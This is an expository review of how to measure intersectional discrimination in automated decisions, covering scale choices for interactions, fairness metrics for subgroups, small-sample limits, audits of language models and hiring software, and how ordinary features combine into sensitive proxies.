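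Odds are more useful than differences for modelling because predictions from odds always stay between 0 and 100%. If two attributes each cut an 80% approval rate by 50 points, adding the differences predicts an impossible rate of −20%. Many scoring models add up the effects of features on the logarithm of the odds, so an auditor should use that scale to check whether a lender's model contains a special penalty for a combination. The auditor should use differences to find out how many people the model turns away.

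Kanubala and Valera define discrimination by differences in probability, but they generate their artificial loan data on a different scale, by adding effects inside a curve that turns any number into a probability. If the curve is the usual sigmoid, the effects add on the logarithm of the odds. Suppose the approval rate is 80% for people with neither attribute and 60% for people with only one. With no interaction term, the generator would approve 36% of people with both attributes, 4 points below the 40% expected from adding the two 20-point drops. By their own definition, data that they built as "multiple" can therefore contain a small interaction. They use these data to test fairness measures, so the categories in those tests overlap slightly.

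Epidemiologists have argued about scales for decades, and those who study intersectionality inherited the argument. Greta Bauer (2014), in *Incorporating intersectionality theory into population health research methodology*, warned that researchers were confusing theorists' metaphors with similar-sounding statistical terms. For example, Deborah King suggested that racism and sexism multiply, but she was not proposing that anyone multiply risk ratios. The confusion persists in *Understanding unequal ageing*, which calls the interaction term in a linear model a test for "multiplicative" interaction, although that term measures how far the combined effect departs from a sum.

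In a later review, *Intersectionality in quantitative research*, Bauer, Churchill and colleagues (2021) examined 707 papers published up to May 2020. Of the 196 that used regression with interaction terms, 57.1% reported interactions only on a multiplicative scale, mostly because they used logistic regression or a similar method that works this way by default. Among these 196 papers, 123 used models that work with logarithms, and only 9 of those took the extra steps needed to report interactions on the additive scale. Bauer and colleagues consider the additive scale more relevant both to causes and to public health. Whitcomb and Naimi (2023) report that recent work favours it too, and suggest that multiplicative analysis is common partly because epidemiologists have long relied on case-control studies, which compare people with and without a disease and often yield only odds ratios.

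The case for differences is strong when the outcome is a count of people who lose something. VanderWeele and Knol still advise checking both scales, and publishing all four rates is the simplest way to let readers do that. Bauer and colleagues found that only 57.7% of the papers with clearly defined subgroups reported results for every subgroup.

In some cases the choice of scale makes no difference. If people with neither attribute, only A or only B all have the same approval rate, and people with both have a lower one, no change of scale that preserves the order of the rates can make the effects additive, because the three equal rates stay equal and the fourth stays lower. The catheterization referrals have this form, so the conclusion that Black women faced something beyond the separate effects of race and sex doesn't depend on the scale.

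This is a problem for the hypothesis about hurtful explanations, because nobody knows whether the step from 3 to 4 on a scale from 0 to 10 is as big as the step from 6 to 7. If a letter that mentions both features hurts more than the sum predicts, the excess might disappear on another equally reasonable scale. The result would be much harder to dismiss if neither feature hurt anyone on its own but the two together did.

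### Worse than either part

Many auditors use a simpler rule, which calls the treatment of a subgroup intersectional if it is worse than the treatment of people with either attribute alone. The lender with approval rates of 80%, 60%, 60% and 40% meets this test because 40% is worse than 60%, even though the two effects just add up. *LLM GerryMandering* (Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues, 2026) works out how far the rule misleads people who audit language models.

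A hypothetical model rates a woman 3 points higher than a man on anxiety and a Muslim 4 points higher than a Hindu on depression. If the effects are independent, the model rates a Muslim woman 3 points higher on anxiety and 4 points higher on depression than a Hindu man. Auditors often treat such scores as coordinates and measure the straight-line distance between them, here √(3² + 4²) = 5. A rule that flags any combined effect larger than each separate effect would therefore flag Muslim women, even though the effects don't interact. The distance is 5 rather than 7 because the two effects are on different questionnaires.

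The rule can also miss real interactions. Two effects of equal size always trigger it if the angle between them is less than 120 degrees. At wider angles, they cancel enough that a subgroup with a small interaction can end up closer to the average than people with only one of the attributes.

To test the rule on real models, Rahul and colleagues created 10,000 fictional Indian personas, each with a gender identity, age, sexual orientation, socioeconomic status, religion and caste, and placed each in one of 50 everyday scenes. They assigned the attributes independently, except that religion had to fit caste, so that an effect of poverty could not be mistaken for an effect of age. Thirteen open models then answered 82 questionnaire items about each persona's personality, empathy, anxiety and depression, such as whether "this person is the life of the party". The study covered the 738 pairs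 of attribute values that at least 50 personas shared.

Their alternative to the usual rule starts with a regression that gives every attribute value its own effect and adds nothing extra for combinations. They measure how far each subgroup's average answers lie from this additive prediction. To see how much distance arises by chance, they randomly flip the sign of the part of each persona's answers that the regression can't explain, which cancels any interaction but keeps the separate effects. They repeat this 2,000 times and flag a subgroup in the real data only if it stands out more than the most extreme subgroup does in 95% of the repetitions.

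To test both rules on data where the truth was known, they built 150 datasets from the models' own answers, keeping the separate effects and removing the interactions. The usual rule, with the usual significance test, wrongly flagged an average of 66.1 subgroups per dataset, while the additive test flagged 0.09. Most of the false alarms came from the significance test, which shuffles identities among the personas and so compares each subgroup with what would be expected if identity had no effect at all. A subgroup can therefore pass that test because of two separate biases, with no interaction between them.

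A better significance test got rid of the false alarms, but the rule still found only 32% of the interactions that Rahul and colleagues planted in the data, against 84% for the additive test. They acknowledge that the comparison favours their own additive test, because the planted pattern was one it had found in real answers. Still, the rule has a real weakness with combinations that change the answers in a direction that neither attribute does alone. It did worst on these, and in the smaller of two such trials it found none. Crenshaw's remark about a "particular manner" of subordination describes something like this kind of effect.

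On the models' actual answers, the usual rule flagged 7.1% of the subgroups (52 per model) and the additive test flagged 3.0% (22 per model). Both flagged only about nine of the same subgroups per model. An auditor therefore can't fix the usual rule by making it stricter, because the two methods mostly flag different subgroups.

The biggest interactions in every model involved gender identity and sexual orientation. Under the main prompt wording, the models described queer transgender personas as more extraverted and less anxious than the two labels separately predicted. For anxiety, this is the opposite of compounding, and the effect is tiny, at 0.28 points on a 0-to-21 scale in a typical model. When Rahul and colleagues reworded the prompts, these identities still interacted in most models, but the effect on anxiety weakened or disappeared in most of them.

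The main test could not show whether caste and class interact, because few personas shared each combination. Rahul and colleagues therefore changed only two labels in individual personas, Brahmin to Dalit and rich to poor working class, separately and together. In 12 of the 13 models, the interaction was larger than that between two small changes in age and class, which they used as a baseline. The models rated poor working-class Dalit personas as more conscientious, less extraverted and less neurotic than expected from adding the two separate effects.

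It isn't obvious whether that is a harm, and Rahul and colleagues say that their method does not measure harm. The personas are synthetic, all the data concern India, and the test covers only pairs. Random assignment produced some contradictory personas, such as men described as lesbian, although none of the main findings depends on them. Only about half of the flagged subgroups were flagged again in a fresh sample of personas. The models filled in questionnaires rather than making decisions, so the study can't show how common compounding is in lending or hiring. It does show that many published findings of "intersectional bias" could be two separate biases that don't compound.

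### Interactions made by rounding

Even the additive test worked poorly on whole-number answers, because rounding can make additive effects look purely intersectional. This problem extends well beyond questionnaires. Suppose that a model's underlying score for a persona on some item is 2.2, and that each of two attributes adds 0.2. With one attribute the score is 2.4, which rounds to 2, just as 2.2 does, but with both it is 2.6, which rounds to 3. In the recorded answers, neither attribute has any effect alone, but together they add a whole point.

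Rahul and colleagues found that rounding made almost all of the 738 subgroups depart at least slightly from the additive prediction, though only about three per dataset departed enough that their test was likely to detect it. Excluding those, the test raised at least one false alarm in 20% of the rounded datasets, rather than the 5% they had designed it for. Counting every flag as false raised this to 40%. The published alternatives they tried gave false alarms in at least 73% of datasets. In a control that kept the rounded noise but made the average answers exactly additive, the additive test's false alarm rate returned to about 5%. The test therefore still works, but rounding creates real interactions in the recorded answers that don't exist in the underlying scores.

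A credit threshold rounds a score to one of two answers, approve or refuse. If the Finnish scoring service added up its points for gender and language, the two did not interact in the refused applicant's score, yet he was refused only because he had both attributes. An auditor who looked only at the scoring formula would report two separate biases and miss that their combination led to the refusal.

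### Groups, causes and the theory

The contrast describes groups, but a refused applicant wants to know about their own case. The two can be connected if we assume that neither attribute ever helps anyone. Applicants who lose the loan because of A regardless of B, or because of B regardless of A, then cancel out of the contrast. Counted in refusals, the contrast equals the share of people whom the lender refuses only if they have both attributes, minus the share for whom either attribute alone is enough to cause a refusal.

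The lender with approval rates of 80%, 60%, 60% and 40% has a contrast of zero, so these two shares are equal. Both could be anywhere from zero to 20%. At 20%, one applicant in five would lose the loan only because of the combination, as the Finnish applicant did, but the contrast would still be zero because another one in five would lose it with either attribute alone. VanderWeele and Knol therefore distinguish statistical interactions from mechanisms that need two causes to operate.

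Bright, Malinsky and Thompson (2016), in *Causally interpreting intersectionality theory*, argue that researchers can restate some typical claims of the theory as claims about causes. They use causal graphs, diagrams with arrows from causes to effects, to turn statements about people in several categories into testable predictions. One of their ideas, as Bauer and colleagues summarise it, is "switch intersectionality", in which some causal pathways exist only for people at certain intersections. Crenshaw's example of the marriage fraud rules fits this idea, since a violent husband could not threaten a wife who was a citizen with deportation.

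Some critics doubt that race or sex can be a cause at all, since no experimenter can assign them to people. An auditor of automated decisions can partly avoid this problem by changing the entry for sex or language, leaving everything else alone and running the model again. Rahul and colleagues did much the same by swapping the labels on their personas. But this only measures the effect of the entry. In Kanubala and Valera's simulated lending market, gender and race also affect education and income, and income affects savings, so changing the entry for race doesn't remove the effect that discrimination has already had on the applicant's savings.

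Many scholars object to treating intersectionality as a hypothesis. Bauer and colleagues write that it "structures the question, rather than hypothesizing the answer", and they criticise researchers who assume that people with the most disadvantages must have the worst outcomes. Gasdaglis and Madva worry about any attempt to turn it into a general hypothesis in one field, including causal modelling. *Understanding unequal ageing* argues that the lack of an interaction does not refute the theory, and reports that the large health gaps between subgroups mostly come from additive effects.

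These objections protect intersectionality from a crude test. But if no data could count against the theory, it can't by itself support Singh and colleagues' claim that particular features compound in sensitivity. That claim is an ordinary hypothesis, which could be true of some pairs of features and false of others.

The objectors are right that an additive harm can be more serious than a non-additive one. The first lender approves 80% of people with neither attribute, 60% of people with only one, and 40% of people with both, so its contrast is zero. A second lender might approve 70% of people with both attributes and 80% of everyone else, which gives a contrast of −10 points. An auditor who ranked the lenders by contrast would judge the second to be worse, although people with both attributes are far more likely to get a loan there.

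## Do fairness measures capture intersectional discrimination?

Most auditors use fairness measures, formulas that turn a system's results for different groups into a score, rather than ranking lenders by their interaction contrast. Computer scientists first wrote these formulas for a single protected attribute. Many began to extend them to combinations of attributes after two papers in 2018 showed how much checking one attribute at a time can miss.

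### What single-attribute checks miss

Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), in *Gender Shades*, tested three commercial programs that guess from a photograph whether a person is a man or a woman. Two existing test collections consisted mostly of lighter-skinned people (79.6% and 86.2%), so they assembled photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. They sorted the faces into darker and lighter with a scale that dermatologists use. The error rates were:

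| Program | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |

All three programs had their highest error rates on darker-skinned women, and those rates were higher than the separate effects of skin type and sex would predict when added together. For IBM's program, adding the two effects gives an error rate of 18.8%, but the actual rate was 34.7%. The interaction is clearest in the Face++ results, where skin type made almost no difference to errors on men, but darker-skinned women had nearly six times the error rate of lighter-skinned women. That pattern isn't additive on any scale used to measure error.

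The other paper, by Michael Kearns and colleagues, described "fairness gerrymandering", named after the practice of drawing electoral districts to favour a party. Suppose 100 Black men, 100 white women, 100 Black women and 100 white men apply for loans, and the lender approves all the Black men and white women but nobody else. Half of the Black applicants get a loan, as do half of the white applicants, half of the men and half of the women. An auditor who checks race and sex separately finds equal approval rates, although the rate for each combination of race and sex is either 0% or 100%.

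This can happen unintentionally. A training program told to equalise approval rates by race and by sex can meet both targets by favouring some subgroups at the expense of others. Mild gerrymandering also appears in real data. In *Intersectional Divergence*, Germino, Moniz and Chawla (2025) trained a model on 9,049 records from COMPAS, software that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The model's average error was almost the same for white and non-white people overall, but among women it differed by race.

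### The main measures

Kearns and colleagues proposed subgroup fairness as a remedy. It requires, for every subgroup S in a chosen collection, that

|P(approve) − P(approve | S)| × P(S) ≤ γ.

The first factor is the gap between the subgroup's approval rate and everyone's. The second is the subgroup's share of all applicants, and γ is the amount of unfairness the auditor will tolerate. The collection of subgroups must be limited, because otherwise "everybody the lender refused" would count as a subgroup, with an approval rate of zero. Kearns and colleagues therefore consider only subgroups defined by reasonably simple rules. There can still be far too many to check one by one, and they proved that finding the worst one is, in general, as hard as a learning problem with no known efficient solution.

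James Foulds and colleagues (2020) proposed differential fairness, which compares subgroups with each other and gives each the same importance regardless of size. For any two subgroups S and T, and for any outcome,

e^−ε ≤ P(outcome | S) / P(outcome | T) ≤ e^ε.

If ε is zero, all subgroups have the same rates, and the larger ε is, the more the rates can differ. The idea comes from the "four-fifths rule", under which American regulators suspect a problem when a group's selection rate is below 80% of the highest group's rate. That threshold corresponds to an ε of about 0.22. Morina and colleagues (2019) use two similar measures, "slift", which compares subgroups with each other, and "elift", which compares each subgroup with the whole population.

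Worst-group measures depend only on the most extreme subgroups. A version by Avijit Ghosh and colleagues (2021) amounts to 1 minus the ratio of the lowest subgroup approval rate to the highest. This measure and slift can each be calculated from the other. Both have the weakness that a lender can improve its score by treating the subgroup with the highest approval rate worse. Germino and colleagues saw the same risk in their own measure, which compares errors, so they designed a training method that reduces every subgroup's error towards the lowest.

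Multicalibration, proposed by Úrsula Hébert-Johnson and colleagues (2018), requires a model's scores to match actual outcomes within each subgroup as well as overall. Among applicants given a 20% risk of default, for example, about 20% should default in every subgroup. Approval rates may still be unequal if default rates differ. Mirsch, Wegner and colleagues (2025), in *A Feminist Account of Intersectional Algorithmic Fairness*, point out that a model which matches its training data in this way can carry on historical bias, while equalising approval rates usually reduces accuracy somewhat. In general, a model cannot both match the data in this way and equalise approval rates.

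A more recent proposal, *MIFair* (Monnier, George and colleagues, 2026), uses mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. It calculates the mutual information between the decision and all the protected attributes together. In the gerrymandered example, neither race nor sex alone helps predict who gets a loan, so each shares zero bits of information with the decision. Together they determine the decision completely, so they share one bit with it, the maximum for a yes-or-no decision.

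All of these detect the gerrymandered lender, but that doesn't mean they detect interactions. Consider again the lender that approves 80% of people with neither attribute, 60% of people with either one and 40% of people with both, so that two separate effects add up. Compare it with a lender that approves 40% of people with both attributes and 80% of everyone else, where only the combination matters. If all four subgroups are the same size, the scores are:

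| Measure | Effects add up (80, 60, 60, 40) | Combination only (80, 80, 80, 40) |
|---|---|---|
| Subgroup fairness (largest weighted gap) | 5 points | 7.5 points |
| Slift (ε for approvals) | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Elift | 0.41 | 0.56 |
| Worst-group score | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Interaction contrast | 0 | −40 points |

Slift and the worst-group score are the same for both lenders. The other two measures differ only because the second lender has a higher overall approval rate, so its excluded subgroup is further from that rate. An auditor who saw only a score of 7.5 points couldn't know whether it came from an interaction or from larger separate effects.

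### Too few people

Even as measures of disparity, these formulas are reliable only when each subgroup has enough people. If each of the nine characteristics in Britain's Equality Act had only two values, there would be 512 combinations, and a lender with 10,000 applicants would have an average of about 20 in each. With an approval rate of 50%, the margin of error for a group of 20 is about 22 percentage points. If the lender flipped a coin for every applicant, at least one subgroup would usually have an approval rate of 80% or more and another 20% or less, so a worst-group measure would show severe unfairness where there was none.

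Subgroup fairness weights each gap by the subgroup's size to avoid false alarms, but this means it can miss large gaps in small subgroups. Suppose a lender approves 60% of applicants overall but nobody from a subgroup that makes up 1% of applicants. The weighted gap is 0.6 percentage points, the same as for a subgroup with a quarter of the applicants and an approval rate 2.4 points from the average. If the tolerance γ is one point, the measure allows the lender to reject everyone in the smaller subgroup.

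Foulds and colleagues handle small groups by smoothing, which in effect adds a few imaginary applicants to each subgroup. If we add one approval and one refusal, a subgroup with all three applicants refused gets an estimated approval rate of 1 in 5, while one with all 300 refused gets 1 in 302. This is statistically sensible because three refusals are weak evidence, but it also lets a lender refuse everyone in a very small group and get a moderate score. Multicalibration needs even more data, because an auditor has to check each subgroup at each level of the score. Monnier and colleagues' method needs every small batch of training examples to include all the subgroups, which is difficult in one of their photograph collections, where one subgroup has hundreds of times as many pictures as another.

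Statisticians have tried to make the uncertainty explicit. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) uses one test for large subgroups and another for small ones. The second test simulates the range of approval rates consistent with the few cases available. This work is part of Ferrara's doctoral thesis, *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), which reports that standard checks often flag noise in small subgroups and miss real gaps in large ones. The smallest gap a test can detect depends on the subgroup's size. Ferrara calls the range below that gap a "no-power zone", where the data can't show that the lender is unfair even if it is.

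*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) proposes a score that counts only the part of a gap that chance cannot explain. If a subgroup's approval rate is 18 points below everyone else's and the confidence interval runs from 6 to 30 points below, the gap counts as 6. If the interval runs from 40 points below to 4 above, the gap counts as zero. The paper also introduces a training method that puts little pressure on the model to close gaps that lack statistical support, so that the model doesn't lose accuracy by correcting for noise.

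This is good advice for training a model, but the score is a poor guide to who is harmed. It averages over all the subgroups, including those that count as zero, so adding many tiny subgroups usually lowers it. A zero can mean that the lender treats a subgroup fairly or that too few of its members applied to reveal a gap. An audit report should separate these cases and state the smallest gap it could have found for each subgroup.

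### Do the scores respond to interactions?

Kanubala and Valera tested whether the measures pick up the kind of discrimination that legal scholars call intersectional. They simulated five sets of 10,000 loan decisions, with gender and race assigned independently and at random. Three coefficients set how strongly gender, race and the combination directly affect the decision:

| Dataset | Gender | Race | Both together |
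|---|---|---|---|
| No bias | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Single-axis | 2.00 | 0 | 0 |
| Multiple (additive) | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Intersectional | 0 | 0 | 2.00 |
| Compounded | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.18 |

Kanubala and Valera calculated subgroup unfairness, slift, elift and a worst-group measure for the decisions. Scores were lowest for the unbiased data and rose in order through single-axis, intersectional, multiple and compounded bias. They concluded that the measures are more sensitive to additive discrimination than to interactions, and so fail to match the legal idea of intersectional discrimination. Every score also rose steadily as they strengthened either kind of bias, so a given score could come from either.

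The second finding is sound, as the two lenders above illustrate, but the ranking is much weaker evidence. The dataset labelled "intersectional" has the problem already noted in Kanubala and Valera's formulas, which measure separate effects as averages. If the subgroups are of equal size, a penalty of d points on Black women alone produces an average gap of d/2 by gender and d/2 by race, so the dataset counts as compounded under their definition.

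When the subgroups are the same size, only the gerrymandered pattern meets this definition of intersectional discrimination. In that pattern, white women and Black men have the same approval rate, and Black women have the same rate as white men. A harm that falls only on Black women therefore does not qualify, although it is the harm Crenshaw's theory is best known for.

The coefficients raise another doubt. The formula that decides each loan shifts people with both attributes by 1.75 units in the additive dataset (0.85 + 0.90) and by 2.00 in the intersectional one, and it doesn't shift people with neither attribute. If nothing else differed, the gap between the best and worst subgroups would be larger in the intersectional dataset, and slift and the worst-group measure would score it higher. They scored it lower, so something else must have produced the ranking. This could be the indirect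 effect of gender and race through education, income and loan size, whose strength the paper's tables don't list. Chance could also have contributed, since Kanubala and Valera drew each dataset only once.

They also rescaled each measure so that the lowest of the five datasets scored 0 and the highest scored 1. They took the near-zero scores for the unbiased data as a sign that the measures don't raise false alarms, but the rescaling gives the lowest dataset a zero whatever its original score. When they measured the predictions of a classifier trained on the data, the unbiased dataset scored above zero on two of the eight measures, which means that a deliberately biased dataset scored lower on those two.

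A fairer test would give the worst-off subgroup the same approval rate in the additive and intersectional datasets and repeat the simulation many times. The two lenders in the earlier table meet the first condition, and none of the measures in it is higher for the additive lender. The measures summarise how far apart subgroups are, whatever the cause. An auditor has to calculate the interaction separately to find out whether effects compound.

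### Testing one applicant at a time

A refused applicant who alleges discrimination has to show what happened in their own case. *Counterfactual Situation Testing* (Alvarez and Ruggieri, 2025) adapts a legal technique that compares the complainant with similar people inside and outside the protected group. In the technique's usual form, if a bank refuses a woman with a salary of 35,000 and 7,048 in her account, the investigator finds men with about the same salary and balance and checks how many of them the bank refused.

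Alvarez and Ruggieri object that this comparison takes her salary as given, although her sex may have lowered it. Their method begins with a causal model, a set of equations for how sex affects salary and how salary affects savings. In their example, the equations imply that as a man she would have had a salary of 50,796 and savings of 13,852. The method then compares the outcomes of women like her with those of men like this imagined counterpart. It found more cases of discrimination than the usual comparison in both simulated and real data. Its weakness is that the result depends on the equations, which Alvarez and Ruggieri acknowledge no one can prove correct. They see the model as a statement that experts and the parties involved can debate.

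If the complainant is also non-white, there are two ways to test her claim. To prove what Alvarez and Ruggieri call multiple discrimination, she must show that the bank discriminated against her as a woman and, separately, as a non-white person. To prove intersectional discrimination, she compares herself directly with white men. Alvarez and Ruggieri found that the first test misses cases that the second catches, which legal scholars had feared but nobody had tested.

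Suppose a bank lends to anyone with a salary of at least 50,000, and a non-white woman who earns 35,000 applies. The model implies that she would earn 8,000 more if she were a man, 8,000 more if she were white, and 16,000 more if she were both. As a non-white man or a white woman, she would earn 43,000 and still be refused. As a white man, she would earn 51,000 and get the loan. Tests that change only her gender or only her race therefore find no discrimination, although the two disadvantages together lead the bank to refuse her.

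In this example, the effects on her salary simply add up. Alvarez and Ruggieri therefore use "intersectional" for discrimination against people in the combined group, whether or not the effects interact, while Kanubala and Valera use the word only for interactions. The first meaning is more useful to a complainant, because she needs to show that the bank would have treated a white man differently, not that the effects compound.

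### A hiring system in use

Most of this evidence comes from simulations and standard research datasets. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) instead uses real recommendations from pymetrics, a company that screens job applicants with online games. The data covered about 4.2 million applications by 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers. For each position, a model compared the applicant's play with that of current employees to decide whether to recommend the applicant. Applicants who were not recommended probably never reached a human reviewer.

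Across all positions, the models recommended 58.3% of white applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The ratio is 0.90, which satisfies the four-fifths rule, as the company's own researchers had reported. But American guidelines apply the rule to each job, so Bommasani and colleagues recalculated the ratio for each position. They counted a position as having adverse impact if the ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was statistically significant after correcting for multiple tests. About 10.6% of positions had adverse impact against Black applicants and 5.3% against Asian applicants. Black applicants sent 25.87% of their applications to positions with adverse impact against them.

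Pooling results across jobs hid the discrimination, just as checking one attribute at a time hides gerrymandering. Bommasani and colleagues give the example of an algorithm that recommends only men as doctors and only women as nurses, yet can recommend men and women at equal rates overall. Their main analysis divides the data by job, which is not a demographic attribute. The study is strong evidence that averages can conceal discrimination, but its headline figures don't measure whether the effects of race and sex compound.

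An appendix does break the results down by race and sex, and it shows little sign of compounding. The models recommended 58.3% of white men, 58.2% of white women, 52.0% of Black men and 53.0% of Black women. Adding the separate effects of race and sex predicts 51.9% for Black women, about one point below their actual rate. Asian women did about two points worse than predicted, at 51.9% against 54.0%. These are pooled rates, so they could hide larger interactions in particular jobs. Bommasani and colleagues judged that the disparities for each racial group were similar for men and women.

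The finer division also reduced the number of jobs they could test. They excluded positions with fewer than 30 applicants who had stated their race, and 60 percent of applicants had not. Their percentages imply that they could test about 770 positions for Black applicants overall but only about 660 for Black women.

New York City's rules for audits of hiring software already require separate ratios for combinations of sex and race, but let auditors leave out any category that makes up less than 2% of the data. Bommasani and colleagues add that the city's worked example seems to merge data from several employers. An audit could therefore follow the rules and still miss discrimination against a small subgroup or in a particular job.

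Public data can make combinations of traits even harder to study. Bo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Failing on Bias Mitigation*, trained models to predict crime rates in the wards of Bristol, and found that standard methods for reducing bias often failed and sometimes made it worse. They also tested combinations of race and religion, but grouped wards by their residents' overall make-up. A ward with many Black residents and many Muslim residents may have few Black Muslim residents, so an unfair prediction for that ward doesn't show how the models would treat Black Muslims.

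### Categories and power

Some critics think the field has misunderstood intersectionality, and even an accurate measure of every subgroup would not satisfy them. In the gerrymandered example, the lender refuses all the Black women and all the white men, and every measure above treats the two exclusions as identical. The philosopher Youjin Kong argued in 2022 that such a measure leaves out the reason the theory was needed. She wrote that research should move "from intersections of protected attributes to intersections of structural oppression" (quoted in Decker, Wegner and Leicht-Scholten, *Challenging "Subgroup Fairness"*, 2024).

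Kong also raises the Pandora's box objection, and adds that researchers who consider only a few attributes to avoid endless subdivision choose those attributes arbitrarily. Some have answered that researchers should study only subgroups large enough for statistical significance. Johannes Himmelreich and colleagues (2024) reject this on moral grounds, appealing to prioritarianism, the view that helping people matters more the worse off they are. Small subgroups often suffer the worst injustices, so a rule that ignores them neglects the people with the strongest claim to help.

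The statisticians can reply that a moral claim doesn't create data. If 20 people apply, no formula can reveal whether the lender treats them 10 points worse than others. A partial solution is to borrow information from larger groups. A regression can estimate the approval rate for Black women over 60 from the rates for Black applicants, for women and for older people, and depart from that estimate only when the data strongly support doing so. Germino and colleagues cite work by Herlihy and colleagues that uses regression to get good estimates for small groups. But these estimates start by assuming that the effects add up, so they are least reliable for small groups whose disadvantages compound. Collecting more data on the group, or interviewing its members, avoids that assumption.

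Anaelia Ovalle and colleagues (2023) used Collins's matrix of domination to review 30 papers on fairness in AI. They found that even papers that begin by discussing power often treat intersectionality as a list of subgroups, and that some assume better subgroup scores amount to social justice. Anna Lauren Hoffmann had argued earlier that equal error rates can hide very unequal consequences. Two applicants may be equally likely to be wrongly refused, but the refusal may harm one far more than the other. In Singh and colleagues' terms, the stakes differ, and none of the measures above takes stakes into account.

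Researchers could measure some of what these criticisms describe. An auditor could give more weight to errors that do more harm. A causal model like Alvarez and Ruggieri's can include the effect of discrimination on salary, which accounts for some of the history that Kong wants considered. Decker and colleagues, who share most of Kong's objections, accept that subgroup comparisons are important for making bias visible. They propose that developers design systems with personas, fictional people based on the experiences of those affected. Personas might alert a developer to a harm that nobody had thought to measure, but they can't show how often it happens.

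Mirsch and colleagues go furthest, listing ten aims for developers that include questioning whether a system is neutral, thinking about how it uses protected attributes and involving people who face several disadvantages. They also hold that developers should sometimes not deploy a system at all. No fairness measure could lead to that conclusion alone, because each one presupposes that the system will be used and measures only how evenly it treats people.

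Whether withholding a system helps depends on what replaces it. If a lender drops its scoring model because it can't check how the model treats a small group, a loan officer may make the decisions instead, and the group will be just as small in an audit of the officer's decisions. The case for not deploying is strongest when the decision itself is the problem, as when a city predicts crime to send more police to wards they already patrol heavily.

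## How do ordinary features combine into sensitive ones?

A model can discriminate by a protected attribute even when that attribute is not among its inputs. A proxy is a feature that is not itself protected but carries information about a protected attribute, and several weak proxies together can be as informative as a strong one. Ordinary features can become sensitive in combination in three ways. They can reveal a hidden fact about a person (inference), single out one person (identification), or describe a hardship that none of them describes alone (circumstance).

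### Inference

*Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions* (2025) imagines a bank whose lending model predicts more defaults among divorced people. US law forbids lenders to refuse a loan because of marital status, but the bank also knows whether applicants have changed their surname and how many joint accounts they hold. Some invented figures for 1,000 women who apply show what those two features can reveal:

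| Applicants | Divorced | Married | Never married | Share divorced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100 | 500 | 400 | 10% |
| Recently changed surname | 30 | 40 | 2 | 42% |
| No joint account | 90 | 100 | 390 | 16% |
| Both | 27 | 8 | 2 | 73% |

A woman with a new surname has more often just married than divorced, and a woman with no joint account has usually never married. But a woman with both a new surname and no joint account is probably divorced. Of the women with both features, 10 in 37 are not divorced, and a model that relies on the combination will treat them as if they were.

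A statistician can check for this by adding marital status to the model. In the paper's example, the other two features then lose all their predictive power, which shows that they were only proxies for marital status. Real features are rarely pure proxies. Income, for instance, may be a proxy for sex and still help predict whether a person can repay.

Ordinary data can reveal health conditions in the same way. The Ada Lovelace Institute (2025) describes a courier company that tracks its employees' work phones and notices that one employee regularly visits a clinic at lunchtime. One visit might be a delivery, but a regular pattern suggests a medical condition that the employee never disclosed.

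### Identification

In the 1990s, a Massachusetts state agency gave researchers hospital records of state employees with the names removed. Latanya Sweeney, then a graduate student in computer science, bought the voter list for the city of Cambridge for $20 and used it to find the governor's records. Six voters shared his date of birth, three of those were men, and only one lived in his postcode. In 2000 she estimated that postcode, sex and full date of birth together could single out 87% of Americans. Philippe Golle recalculated the figure in 2006 and got about 63%.

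Eighty years of birth dates and two sexes make 58,400 combinations. If a postcode has 10,000 residents, each equally likely to have any combination, about 84% of them have one that no one else there has.

A lender already knows who its applicants are, so inference matters more than identification to someone it refuses. Identification matters when somebody else sees the file. Rotterdam, for example, refused to give journalists the data behind its welfare fraud model and sent charts instead, but the journalists found real records in the charts' code. The records had no names or postcodes, but the model's inputs included age, number of children and the exact number of days at the current address. A neighbour who knew those three facts about someone could probably have found that person's record.

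### Circumstance

Many people are single parents, many work part-time, and many have been behind with the rent. Someone in all three situations probably can't work more hours because nobody else can look after the children, and can't catch up on the rent without working more hours. As in Crenshaw's example of the immigrant wife, each problem prevents the usual solution to another. Together, the three facts describe a situation that the applicant may not want a lender to spell out, even though combining them reveals no secret.

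Some lending data suggest that such hardships compound. In *Fair Models in Credit*, Kim, Lessmann and colleagues (2023) studied 129,457 borrowers who took loans of up to €700 from an online lender in Spain between 2013 and 2019. About 65% of all borrowers repaid, compared with 64% of those under 25 and 59% of single parents. Adding the two gaps predicts a repayment rate of about 58% for young single parents, but only 52% repaid. These figures measure repayment, not a model's decisions, although they leave out everyone the lender turned away.

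Kim and colleagues then trained a model to predict repayment, leaving out gender, age, marital status, single parenthood and number of children. They scored it by comparing how often it would approve people in two groups, separately for those who in fact repaid and those who defaulted, and averaging the two gaps. A score of 0 means equal treatment, and they accepted anything between −0.10 and 0.10. Every attribute passed when they checked it alone. Several combinations with age failed:

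| Comparison | Under 25 | 25 and over | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| One or two children, against none | −0.140 | 0.005 | −0.145 |
| Three or more children, against none | −0.144 | −0.026 | −0.118 |
| Single parents, against everyone else | −0.121 | −0.061 | −0.060 |

The last column is the first gap minus the second, the same contrast as for approval rates. Having children hurt young applicants far more than older ones, so youth and parenthood compounded. Gender and single parenthood did not compound, since the gap for single parents was −0.063 among women and −0.074 among men.

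There are two reasons to treat the results with some caution. If the figures for single parents by age are right, the overall gap for single parents should be −0.061 or worse, but the study reports −0.026, so it may have calculated the two differently. The score counts a refusal as a loss even when the applicant would have defaulted, though such a refusal may have spared them a debt.

Since the model never saw anyone's family status, Kim and colleagues suggest that it picked up the information through proxies. This is plausible because the lender's original list of features included the number of payments to hospitals, as well as stated income and income per person, which together give household size. But Kim and colleagues did not test whether the model could infer who was a single parent. It may instead have learned that people with certain spending patterns repay less often.

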